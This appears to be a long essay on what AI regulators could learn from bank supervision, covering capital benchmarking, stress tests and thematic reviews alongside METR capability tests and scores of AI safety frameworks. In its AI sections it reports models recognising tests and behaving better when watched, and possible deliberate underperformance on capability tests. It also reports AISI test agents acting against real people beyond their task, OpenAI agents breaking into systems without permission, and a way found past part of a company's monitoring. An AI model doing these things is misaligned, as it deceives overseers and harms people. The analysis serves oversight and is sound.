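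The answers affect how much capital a bank needs. A bank's minimum capital depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Many large banks set the weights with their own statistical formulas, called internal models. Lower weights let a bank hold less capital, so it has a reason to prefer an optimistic model.

### One portfolio, many answers

In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published its first study of how consistently banks measure market risk. *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* combined public data on large banks with a test in which 15 internationally active banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. Public data alone could not show whether a bank with low risk-weighted assets had safer investments or a more lenient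 formula.

A second round followed that December, covered in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It used more complex and representative trading positions, along with surveys of banks' and supervisors' practices. The results broadly confirmed those of the first round, and banks' answers typically varied more for more complex positions. The Committee cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show how far banks' figures could differ, not how far they do differ on real holdings. A common test for AI has the same limit, because a model's danger also depends on who can use it and the controls around it.

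EU law now requires an annual benchmarking exercise, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, publishes the results. In June, EBA (2026) reported on 43 banks' internal models for market risk, the risk of losses on traded investments. The banks' estimates of Value at Risk varied little by historical standards, but their estimates of losses in a market crisis varied more. Supervisors considered most of the deviations among internal models justified. Banks also use a standardised method, in which regulators prescribe more of the calculation, and results from its main component differed by an average of 8%. Under that method, the EBA flagged seven banks for further review.

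Commodities remained a weak spot, partly because the samples were small. An AI regulator would have small samples in every comparison, since there are only about five leading US developers. One unusual company would shift the average, and the regulator could not easily tell which company was the outlier.

For loans, the EBA compares banks' estimates for their real borrowers, mainly the probability that a borrower will default and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. The EBA (2026) report on credit risk also shows how much a bank's estimate depends on the rules it follows. Banks estimate default risk once for capital rules and again for their accounts. For home loans, the median bank's accounting estimate was 63% of its regulatory one, and the middle half of banks ranged from 44% to 91%. Some of the difference is deliberate, because capital rules add safety margins and use long-run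 averages. But comparing one bank's accounting figure with another's regulatory figure would reveal very little about either.

Differences in real risk explain some of the variation between banks' risk estimates. Banks with more loan defaults over the past ten years generally report higher default probabilities, but the EBA found that some variation remains. Between 2015 and 2024, banks' default probabilities moved closer together for several types of loan, while their estimates of losses after default showed no clear trend. The EBA has been trying to harmonise banks' estimation methods since 2016, and some banks are still changing their models.

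The ECB went further and inspected the models themselves. In 2016 it began a targeted review of banks' internal models to make sure that they gave different results only when the underlying risks differed. ECB (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks. The ECB found that banks had underestimated their risk. It issued more than 5,000 findings with binding deadlines, and risk-weighted assets under the models it investigated rose by 12%, or about €275 billion.

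One cause was that banks had underestimated their losses when a borrower goes bust, according to *Eurozone banks underreport risky assets*, a Reuters report carried by IFA Magazine. The corrections lowered banks' capital ratios by an average of 0.7 percentage points between 2018 and 2021. The ECB still let banks use internal models, in some cases with conditions. The project took five years. The 12% is only the net effect of correcting the methods, so individual banks' errors may have been much larger.

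Bank supervisors can also check a bank's estimates against what later happens. If a bank expects 1% of its borrowers to default each year but 2% do for a decade, its model is wrong, whatever other banks report. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, so a common test could show that two developers' methods give different results without showing which method is right.

### The same tasks for every model

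An AI regulator could copy the imaginary portfolio by giving every developer's model the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much work that takes. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, to learn roughly how long each takes a person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

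Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose the software for running it and to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. METR then runs the model six times on every task, with limits on time and on tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, and people review any runs in which the model may have cheated. The thousand or so runs should take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

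The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score a great deal. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each task in the mixed group, it should solve about 50% of all the tasks with one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each, it should solve about 67% if a single success is enough.

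Tools are harder to standardise. METR chooses tools to suit each model, because a model trained with one set may do badly with another. Identical tools would handicap some models, even if they made the test look fairer. A regulator could report two scores for each model, one with standard tools and one with the best available tools, using the same computing budget for both. A large gap would show that the result depends heavily on tools, which a determined attacker might also build.

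### What a regulator could learn from two sets of scores

Suppose five developers each report what share of a set of hacking tasks their strongest model solves. The regulator then gives all five models the same test. The table shows two possible outcomes, using invented numbers.

| Developer | Case 1: company's own score | Case 1: common test | Case 2: company's own score | Case 2: common test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
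| A | 22% | 52% | 52% | 31% |
| B | 35% | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| C | 48% | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| D | 63% | 57% | 55% | 66% |
| E | 81% | 58% | 54% | 83% |

In the first case, the companies' own scores are 59 points apart, but their models score within six points of each other on the common test, so most of the apparent difference comes from the companies' methods. A regulator relying on the companies' reports would have concentrated on E, when the more urgent problem may be at A. If A had promised extra security once its model could solve 40% of these tasks, A would have concluded from its own tests that it had plenty of time, but the common test shows that its model is already past that threshold. The ECB found roughly the same problem at banks that underestimated their losses, and the remedy is similar. A should improve its tests and adopt the precautions that the higher score calls for.

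E's high score also needs an explanation. E may have used easier tasks, or it may know how to get more out of its model than the regulator's testers do. The regulator should ask for E's set-up and try it on the other four models. If their scores rise too, the common test was underestimating all five models.

In the second case, the companies' own scores are within four points of each other, but the common test spreads the models across 52 points. E's safeguards may be designed for a much weaker model than the one it has, so the regulator should examine E first. It should also ask how five companies using different methods got almost the same score. They may have chosen similar tests, or stopped testing once their results resembled their rivals'. A's low result on the common test could mean that its own test overstated its model's capabilities or that the common test doesn't suit its model.

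Real results would be less clear-cut than either case. With a limited number of tasks, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so a regulator should publish the margin of error next to each score.

### Comparing what companies promise

Outsiders can compare developers' published safety policies without any access to their models. In the most detailed attempt, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

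They also calculated that a company adopting all the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%, almost three times the median, which makes it harder for a company to argue that better commitments are impractical. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. In risk analysis the best practices reached only 28%, so copying competitors would help much less there. The companies may not yet know how to do risk analysis well.

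Nearly all the companies shared some weaknesses. Most said almost nothing about how they would look for dangers they had not already thought of. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could do the same without breaking their own policies.

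The scores depend on judgment, and Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that others can challenge it. The criteria are also open to dispute. They come from a risk management framework led by Siméon Campos, who also contributed to the study. A company might reasonably object that it should not have to resemble a nuclear plant in every respect, but that would not excuse vague thresholds.

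The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technology, publishes a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. According to Stelling and colleagues, it uses 33 indicators, so it covers more of a company's conduct in less detail. An index like this suits investors or journalists who want a quick comparison, but a regulator deciding what a company must fix would learn more from the individual scores.

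Neither kind of scoring shows what companies do in practice. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Anthropic ranked first, yet a METR employee found ways past part of its monitoring, and a company with a low score may do more than it has written down. A regulator would have to check what companies do, as the ECB did by reading banks' client files.

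Policy scores could still correct a bad incentive. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less runs less risk of a fine. If officials or outsiders regularly scored the frameworks, a company that made its commitments vaguer would at least get a lower public score. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already become weaker in later versions without clear justification.

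### Released and foreign models

Governments can test a publicly available model without an agreement with its developer. METR's list of time horizons includes American models as well as Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Moonshot (Kimi K2). For models with downloadable weights, METR has to find a computing provider that runs the model correctly and, because the test tasks are private, keeps none of the data. A government could avoid this difficulty by running the models on its own computers.

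Independent testing of released models is the easiest way to extend a comparison to companies that would never accept an inspection, but it cannot cover unreleased models or a company's own controls. It may also miss some released models. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and by August it still had no published estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A nonprofit can choose which models to test, but a regulator comparing a whole sector would have to commit to testing every model above a set level.

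Realistic tests can also do harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing.

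The pause was sensible, but a regulator that relied on a single testing body would have had no new results during it. The new controls may also make results hard to compare with earlier ones, since the same model may score lower with restricted internet access. The institute could measure the effect by retesting an older model under the new conditions.

### Getting a model's best effort

A common test can underestimate every model if the testers are bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. METR's preliminary trials and its checks on token budgets are meant to prevent this. A regulator could also let each developer suggest improvements to the set-up, then apply those improvements to competitors' models. Developers know their own models best, but a company that would face stricter duties after a high score has little reason to help raise it. The regulator should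 therefore use the higher of its own score and the company's when deciding what precautions are necessary.

Automatic scoring can err in the other direction. A March study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and an automated test passed. METR concluded that a naive reading of such scores could exaggerate how useful the agents are. For hacking, the automatic check is closer to what matters, because an attacker who breaks into a computer has succeeded regardless of the code's quality.

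*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares public benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that models can do with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this gap as evidence against influential AI forecasts. Readers can use the two companies' figures to judge whose model is better only if OpenAI and Google define tasks and success the same way.

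### When every model passes

A test can rank models only while they get some tasks right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a very good model and an even better one may both score 100%. Researchers call such a test saturated, and saturation is a growing problem for METR's time horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

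METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If two developers' models both had intervals that wide, a regulator could not tell which was stronger.

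Harder tasks are the obvious remedy. In November METR added some that would take people much longer, and more open-ended ones that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new tests for AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these give stronger models room to improve, but people have to mark them, which takes longer than an automatic check, and markers can disagree.

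Ho and colleagues propose a statistical method for putting results from different tests on a single scale. For example, if an old model and a newer one both took one test, and the newer model and the latest one both took a harder test, the method can compare all three. Regulators could use this to track progress over long periods, but the estimates are weaker when few models have taken both tests.

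Regulators can also trust existing scores more for ranking two developers on the same test than for measuring either one exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time of models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect every model on the same test in a similar way, so it would change their ranking less than their scores.

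Regulators cannot judge from rankings how much models differ in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied a different statistical method to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A rule triggered by a tenfold improvement would therefore be much stricter for some models than for others.

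### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank's formula, which cannot distinguish a test portfolio from a real one, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from real work, an ability called evaluation awareness. In a November study that METR summarised, Uzay Girit and two colleagues used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. OpenAI has reported the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers it thinks the testers want.

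A model's ability to recognise tests can distort comparisons between developers even if every model takes the same test. Suppose two models each break the rules in 10% of real tasks but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it break the rules 1% of the time. If the second recognises one in ten, they will see it do so 9% of the time. The first model will look nine times safer, although both break the rules equally often in real tasks.

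Better tests would reduce the problem. Testers can make files, websites and software tools behave as they would in real work, since models can recognise a test from small inconsistencies. They can also publish, beside the score, how often a model writes that it may be in a test, though this figure would miss suspicions the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where there may be no test to recognise, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

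Monitoring real use also has problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A regulator should therefore give less weight to comparisons of how well models behave than to comparisons of what they can do. A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly, but it would have to hide its ability on many tasks to appear much weaker than it is.

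### Training for the test

Developers may improve their results on whatever a regulator measures without becoming safer in any other way. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in hacking and machine learning. A developer could train its model on similar problems, and solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably raise the model's time horizon. This could happen without any developer intending it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can check the answer.

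Companies want high scores when they advertise a model, but they have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities if high ones would bring stricter rules. A company could train its model to refuse the test's questions or do badly on them while leaving its underlying ability almost intact. A regulator would need to keep its tasks secret and replace them regularly. It would also need to test a version of the model without its refusals, because someone who stole the weights might be able to remove those refusals.

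Developers could also all adopt the regulator's method. Their scores would then agree, as the European banks' Value at Risk figures largely do, but they could all be wrong in the same way. The EBA noticed that since 2022 defaults on some consumer loans had risen faster than banks' estimates of them, a problem that might have been missed by comparing the banks' estimates with one another. An AI regulator could guard against shared errors by requiring developers to keep running their own tests alongside the common one. If a developer's own test found a dangerous ability that the common test had missed, the regulator would know to replace the common test.

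## When have these tools caught an emerging risk in banking?

Since 2005, US regulators have used a data call, a common test and a thematic review to deal with three serious weaknesses at large banks. Only the first was still an emerging risk, one that had not yet caused large losses. In all three cases, someone had already noticed trouble at individual firms, and regulators used the sector-wide tool to find out how widespread it was and to get it fixed.

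### The backlog of unconfirmed trades

A credit derivative is a contract that transfers the risk that a borrower will default. In the most common kind, a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if a named company fails to pay its debts. *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes how the market grew too fast for its paperwork to keep up. The market's face value rose from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to more than $34 trillion five years later.

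After two parties agree a trade, they should confirm the terms in writing to catch any mistakes. The dealers, which were large banks and securities firms, did much of this by fax. They fell behind as the average number of trades at a large firm rose from 644 a week in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005. Hedge funds added to the backlog by transferring their side of a contract to someone else without telling the original dealer, who might find out months later, when a payment came from the wrong company. These transfers made up 13% of trading but 40% of the trades left unconfirmed for more than 30 days. A British official called the situation "an accident waiting to happen". If a big company had defaulted, some dealers would not have known who owed them money.

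By late 2003, examiners knew about backlogs at individual US banks, and Britain's regulator wrote to the dealers about them in February 2005. But nobody supervised all the main dealers, so nobody knew the total. Pressing each dealer separately did not work, because a dealer that refused the transfers risked losing hedge fund clients to a rival that allowed them.

In September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in the 14 largest dealers, along with their American, British, German and Swiss supervisors. The regulators listed the information they needed, and the dealers designed a common form. Each month a dealer sent its figures to its own supervisor and to Markit, a data company. Markit gave all the regulators and dealers the totals and averages, so each dealer could see whether it was slower than its competitors.

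The figures for September 2005 showed 153,860 unconfirmed trades, 97,650 of which had waited more than 30 days. The dealers promised to cut the older group in stages and beat every target.

| Date | Promised cut | Trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2005 | Starting point | 97,650 | Starting point |
| January 31, 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 30, 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
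| June 30, 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 31, 2006 | None | 5,558 | 94% |

The dealers did this mainly by confirming more trades electronically (85% in October 2006, up from 46%) and by ending the unannounced transfers. By the end of November 2005, 2,000 firms had signed an industry agreement to ask the original dealer before transferring a trade. The industry deserves some of the credit, because it had launched an electronic system in 2003 and issued the agreement shortly before the September meeting. But its trade body had been trying to fix the transfers since at least 2002, and the dealers told GAO that official pressure had persuaded reluctant clients to sign.

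This was an early catch, because only two of the dealers that GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more through an error linked to the backlog, and both considered the loss immaterial. The dealers were also lucky that few of the companies covered by these contracts defaulted while the backlog was at its worst.

By March 2007 the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days had climbed back to 11,940, reversing part of the improvement. However, four more dealers were reporting by then, and monthly trading had grown by 82% since October. The form also measured how promptly dealers confirmed trades, not whether sellers could pay. GAO later warned that wider risks were hard to monitor because no single regulator had authority over everyone in the market.

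### The stress test of 2009

In February 2009 the US government announced a stress test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to find out whether their capital could absorb the losses of a deeper recession. These companies held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The test was hardly an early warning, since they had already taken nearly $400 billion in losses in the 18 months to December 2008 and investors could not tell which of them could survive more.

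GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) describes how the test worked. The regulators wrote one bad scenario for 2009 and 2010, in which unemployment rose above 10% and house prices fell by more than a quarter. Each company estimated its own losses and revenue in that scenario. Teams of examiners, economists and accountants checked the estimates, collected more data and made their own. A central group then compared all 19 results for consistency. To pass, a company had to end 2010 with capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, including common equity, the part that absorbs losses first, of at least 4%.

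Using the same scenario, most of the companies had calculated that they needed no more capital. The regulators concluded that ten of them needed $74.6 billion more in total, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. The economic assumptions were identical, so the disagreement came from how each side estimated the losses a recession would cause. The regulators assumed that 9.1% of loans would go bad over two years, a higher rate than American banks had suffered even in the Great Depression.

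The Federal Reserve published the results on May 7, less than three months after the announcement. By November, nine of the ten companies had raised the money without the government's help. The Treasury put $3.8 billion into the tenth, the car lender GMAC. Common equity across the 19 companies rose by 51% during 2009.

It is harder to say whether the regulators' loss estimates were right. GAO found that the companies' 2009 loan losses, at $141 billion, were 38% lower than half of the two-year estimate. But output and house prices held up better than in the scenario, so the lower losses don't prove that the regulators had overestimated. They clearly underestimated losses at GMAC, which exceeded the two-year estimates in several categories within a year.

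The test probably helped to calm investors too. Banks sold $63 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2009, after almost none in the first. At the start of May, the average yearly cost of insuring the debt of 12 of the companies against default was 4.2% of the amount insured, and a month later it was 2.5%. But it had been 6.1% in March, so much of the recovery came before anyone had seen the results. The government had also promised to supply capital to any company that could not raise it, which made bad results much less dangerous to publish.

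Regulators could have acted sooner. In reviews across several banks between 2006 and 2008, examiners found that the banks' own stress tests were too mild, too infrequent and too narrow. GAO concluded that the regulators had not pushed forcefully enough for improvements. The 2009 test, by contrast, put a dollar figure on each bank's weakness and set a date for fixing it.

### Sales practices after Wells Fargo

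In September 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened more than two million accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, which supervises national banks, ordered a review of sales practices at all the large and midsize banks it oversaw. The OCC added the governance of sales practices to its list of key risks only after the scandal, according to a January report by Morning Consult (2017).

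The review covered more than 40 banks, and the examiners presented their conclusions to senior OCC officials in December 2017. American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone* reports that the examiners sent individual banks 252 notices of weaknesses to correct, about six per bank, and issued five that applied to the whole industry. The figures came from a consultant whom the OCC had briefed, and Curry's successor, Joseph Otting, later confirmed the 252 figure, according to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*.

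The examiners found that other banks had also opened accounts without proof of the customer's consent, but they did not find the systematic abuse seen at Wells Fargo. The usual causes were short sales promotions with weak controls, poor procedures for opening and closing accounts, and misconduct by a few employees. Some banks responded by contacting customers after opening an account, or by holding back an employee's bonus until the customer had used the account. Banks also began to combine whistleblowers' reports with customers' complaints. Most had collected both for years but kept them apart, so they might have missed a pattern that appeared in both.

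The review came too late for Wells Fargo's customers but may have come early enough to help customers of other banks. Outsiders can't check, because the OCC decided not to publish its findings. Other banks also had a strong reason to fix their sales practices without any examiner's help after seeing what happened to Wells Fargo. The National Employment Law Center, an advocacy group, had published a report on aggressive sales targets in June 2016, three months before Curry ordered the review.

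The same review might produce fewer notices today, because the OCC has followed the Federal Reserve in focusing on material financial risk. In February 2026, the OCC told banks that it was re-examining its outstanding notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

### Does supervision reduce risk in general?

Three favourable cases can't show how often supervision works. The broadest review of the research is *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), written for the Basel Committee. All 12 contributors work for central banks or bank regulators, so they have some stake in the findings, but they include unfavourable results.

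The evidence is strongest for inspections. Passalacqua and colleagues used data on individual loans from Italian mutual banks and found that, after an inspection, banks admitted to more bad loans, set aside more money for losses and lent less to failing firms. Board members also became more likely to leave. In Portugal, Bonfim and colleagues studied inspections at the eight largest banks during the country's financial rescue. Inspected banks became less likely to refinance firms whose debts exceeded their assets, but only in the loan portfolios inspectors had examined. A bank may therefore respond to a thematic review by fixing only the problems in the area reviewed.

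Most studies of stress tests also find that tested banks take less risk afterwards. Konietschke and colleagues compared European banks in the 2016 and 2018 tests with banks outside them, and found that the tested banks shifted their lending away from riskier borrowers and became less profitable. Lubberink was less positive about the same two tests, because the banks that did badly struggled to strengthen their capital. In the United States, Cortés and colleagues found that smaller banks outside the tests seemed to pick up some of the business that tested banks had dropped. Part of the risk may therefore have moved to banks that supervisors were watching less closely.

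Caiazza and colleagues found that after Italian supervisors penalised a bank over its lending, similar banks that had not been penalised also changed their behaviour. Delis and colleagues studied American banks from 2000 to 2010 and found that penalties for problems such as a lack of capital did not make the banks safer, possibly because the penalties came too late.

Badev and colleagues mostly report the direction of these effects and seldom their size. One exception is from Britain, where De-Ramon and colleagues found that when supervisors raised a bank's capital requirement, its capital rose by roughly the same amount. This shows that banks comply with capital requirements, but it doesn't measure how many failures the extra capital prevented. Badev and colleagues found a lack of research on horizontal reviews and peer benchmarking. The case for these two of the three tools an AI regulator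 might borrow therefore rests on individual episodes and studies of related methods.

Better research would be difficult. If supervisors inspect only some banks, the others may hear about it and improve too, and comparing the two groups would then understate the benefit of the inspections. Results can take years to appear, and a growing economy can reduce bad loans whatever supervisors do. Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without supervision. If a large company had defaulted in late 2005, the backlog of unconfirmed trades might have caused chaos or only a few lawsuits. The dealers cleared the backlog, so nobody can know how much harm the New York Fed's effort prevented.

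### What the successes had in common

In the two clearest successes, regulators could measure the problem. They could count the trades that had waited more than 30 days, and they could measure a shortage of capital in dollars. This let them set targets and check whether firms had met them. Sales practices were harder to measure, and it is also harder to tell how much the OCC's review achieved.

The groups of firms were small: 14 dealers, 19 holding companies and a little over 40 banks. The New York Fed could get everyone it needed into one meeting, which mattered because no dealer would stop the transfers alone. The regulators could also insist on a remedy. Credit derivatives were largely unregulated in the United States, but the dealers all had supervisors they could not safely ignore.

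In two of the three cases, a crisis or scandal had already begun, which gave officials a mandate and left firms little room to object. The exception was the backlog of unconfirmed trades, which examiners found through routine supervision. The delays appeared in banks' internal audits and management reports, and the examiners assigned to those banks saw the reports or heard about them from managers. The New York Fed's data call came almost two years later. Without those examiners, the regulators might not have known to count unconfirmed trades.

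Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions. They are few in number, and a regulator could count the times their agents broke into systems without permission. But when OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had done so, no American AI regulator could send examiners to the other developers, as Curry had sent them to the banks.

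## When have they missed one, and why?

Supervisors have missed emerging risks in three ways. Sometimes they see a weakness and fail to act on it, sometimes they see it late and underrate it, and sometimes the risk grows at firms they have no power to examine. An example of the first came in 2006, while the New York Fed was pressing dealers to clear their unconfirmed trades. Federal Reserve examiners were comparing how large banks prepared for a crisis. None of the banks had tested itself against a disaster big enough to ruin it, and the examiners did not make them do so.

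### Seen but not acted on

In March 2009 the GAO told a Senate subcommittee what examiners had known before the financial crisis. *Financial Regulation* (Williams, 2009) drew on examination reports and working papers from 2006 to 2008 for a small number of large institutions, which the law barred the GAO from naming. The sample doesn't represent all large banks, and the auditors had the benefit of hindsight.

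In 2005, examiners concluded that one institution's board and senior managers had failed to oversee financial reporting, internal audit and the amount of risk the institution was taking. The regulator told the board so in 2006, and later examinations found some of the same weaknesses. The examiners still considered the institution's condition adequate, because it had enough capital and could raise more, and because its managers had presented plans for improvement. They took no forceful action until the institution was short of cash.

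At another institution, a regulator wrote in 2005 that managers could not assess risk across the company, had no common definitions of the types of risk, and tended to put earnings ahead of risk management. The regulator kept rating the institution's risk management satisfactory until profits and cash declined in 2007. Examiners then lowered their assessment, citing many of the shortcomings listed in 2005. The satisfactory rating had therefore depended largely on the institution's profits.

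The Federal Reserve's 2006 horizontal review of stress testing produced accurate findings. No bank had a stress test that combined all its major financial risks. Banks tested one product or business line at a time, so a bank could estimate how falling house prices would affect its mortgages without estimating the effect on its other assets. They relied on "intuition" to judge how much more their trading partners might owe them in a market shock. Senior managers were confident in their methods and thought worst-case scenarios implausible.

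Federal Reserve officials gave the GAO several reasons for not pressing harder. They had run the review mainly to learn what banks were doing, and they had no guidance on stress testing or agreed set of good practices to hold banks to. They met the banks' chief risk officers to discuss the findings just before the crisis began. They also expected strong resistance if they demanded tests of events that seemed so unlikely. The findings contributed to official guidance in February 2007, which covered banks' exposure to hedge funds and similar investors but not scenarios that could bankrupt a bank. The ECB, by contrast, published its expectations before its climate review.

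A second horizontal review in 2006 looked at investments backed by pools of mortgages, which were at the centre of the crisis a year later. The regulator noted that these products were growing quickly and that lending standards mattered. But it relied on information from the firms and concentrated on the risks they had identified. Asking every firm the same questions does little good if they all overlook the same risk and examiners do not check the answers against other evidence.

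Nobody was responsible for assessing the risks together. Starting in 2005, the Federal Reserve wrote internal reports on risks at the largest institutions, and the one issued in April 2007 found "no substantial issues of supervisory concern". It noted the rapid growth of mortgage investments and of banks' exposure to hedge funds, but discussed each type of risk separately. It also repeated most analysts' expectation that the housing market would bottom out in mid-2007. The Federal Reserve suspended the reports that summer, when the financial crisis began.

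The examiners' job was harder than this account suggests. One regulator had 64 open findings on risk management and internal controls at a single institution in 2008, and the institution had resolved only a few of them by the following January. Most findings at most banks never lead to a disaster, and the GAO did not count how many similar warnings came to nothing. Even so, the examiners judged urgency poorly. They considered a weakness less serious if the bank was profitable, although profits were high partly because banks were taking the risks that the weak controls had missed.

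The closest AI counterpart is the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw about two months before they understood it. This is only an analogy, because the warning reached the company's staff, not its regulators.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its customers deposited so much of their investors' money that the bank grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were very low.

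When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Accounting rules let a bank leave this loss out of its reported capital if it intends to hold the bond until it matures, because it will then get its money back in full. If the bank has to sell early, it takes the loss. Rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, and over the year SVB's unrealised losses on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion. SVB had also removed the hedging contracts that protected it against rising rates, because it expected rates to fall again.

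Meanwhile, start-ups were finding it harder to raise money and were spending their deposits. On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before finding out whether the bank was sound. They withdrew $42 billion of the bank's $166 billion in deposits the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

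In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reconstructed the bank's supervision. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the state gave SVB an overall rating and separate ratings for particular areas, each on a scale from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient).

| Date | What supervisors did or learned | Overall | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
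|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Told SVB to improve how it managed liquidity, since a few types of customer supplied most of its deposits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | Noted some very large depositors whose balances swung widely | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | Warned that growth was outpacing risk management | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| November 2021 | Found that SVB's planning for a cash shortage fell below expectations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
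| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| June 2022 | Put the parent company on a national watch list | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | Issued new ratings, due the previous year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2022 | Found SVB's interest-rate models unreliable and planned a lower market-risk rating for early 2023 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
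| March 2023 | SVB failed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Silicon Valley Bank failed for lack of cash even though supervisors had rated its liquidity satisfactory. Its overall rating of 3 meant that they had some concerns but thought the bank unlikely to fail.

Supervisors could have lowered SVB's ratings earlier. A new team took over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for stricter supervision, and that autumn it proposed a lower rating for liquidity and discussed one for management. Officials put off the decision for six months to collect more evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. The delay lasted until August 2022, when interest rates were already rising quickly.

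### What the findings and the public data showed

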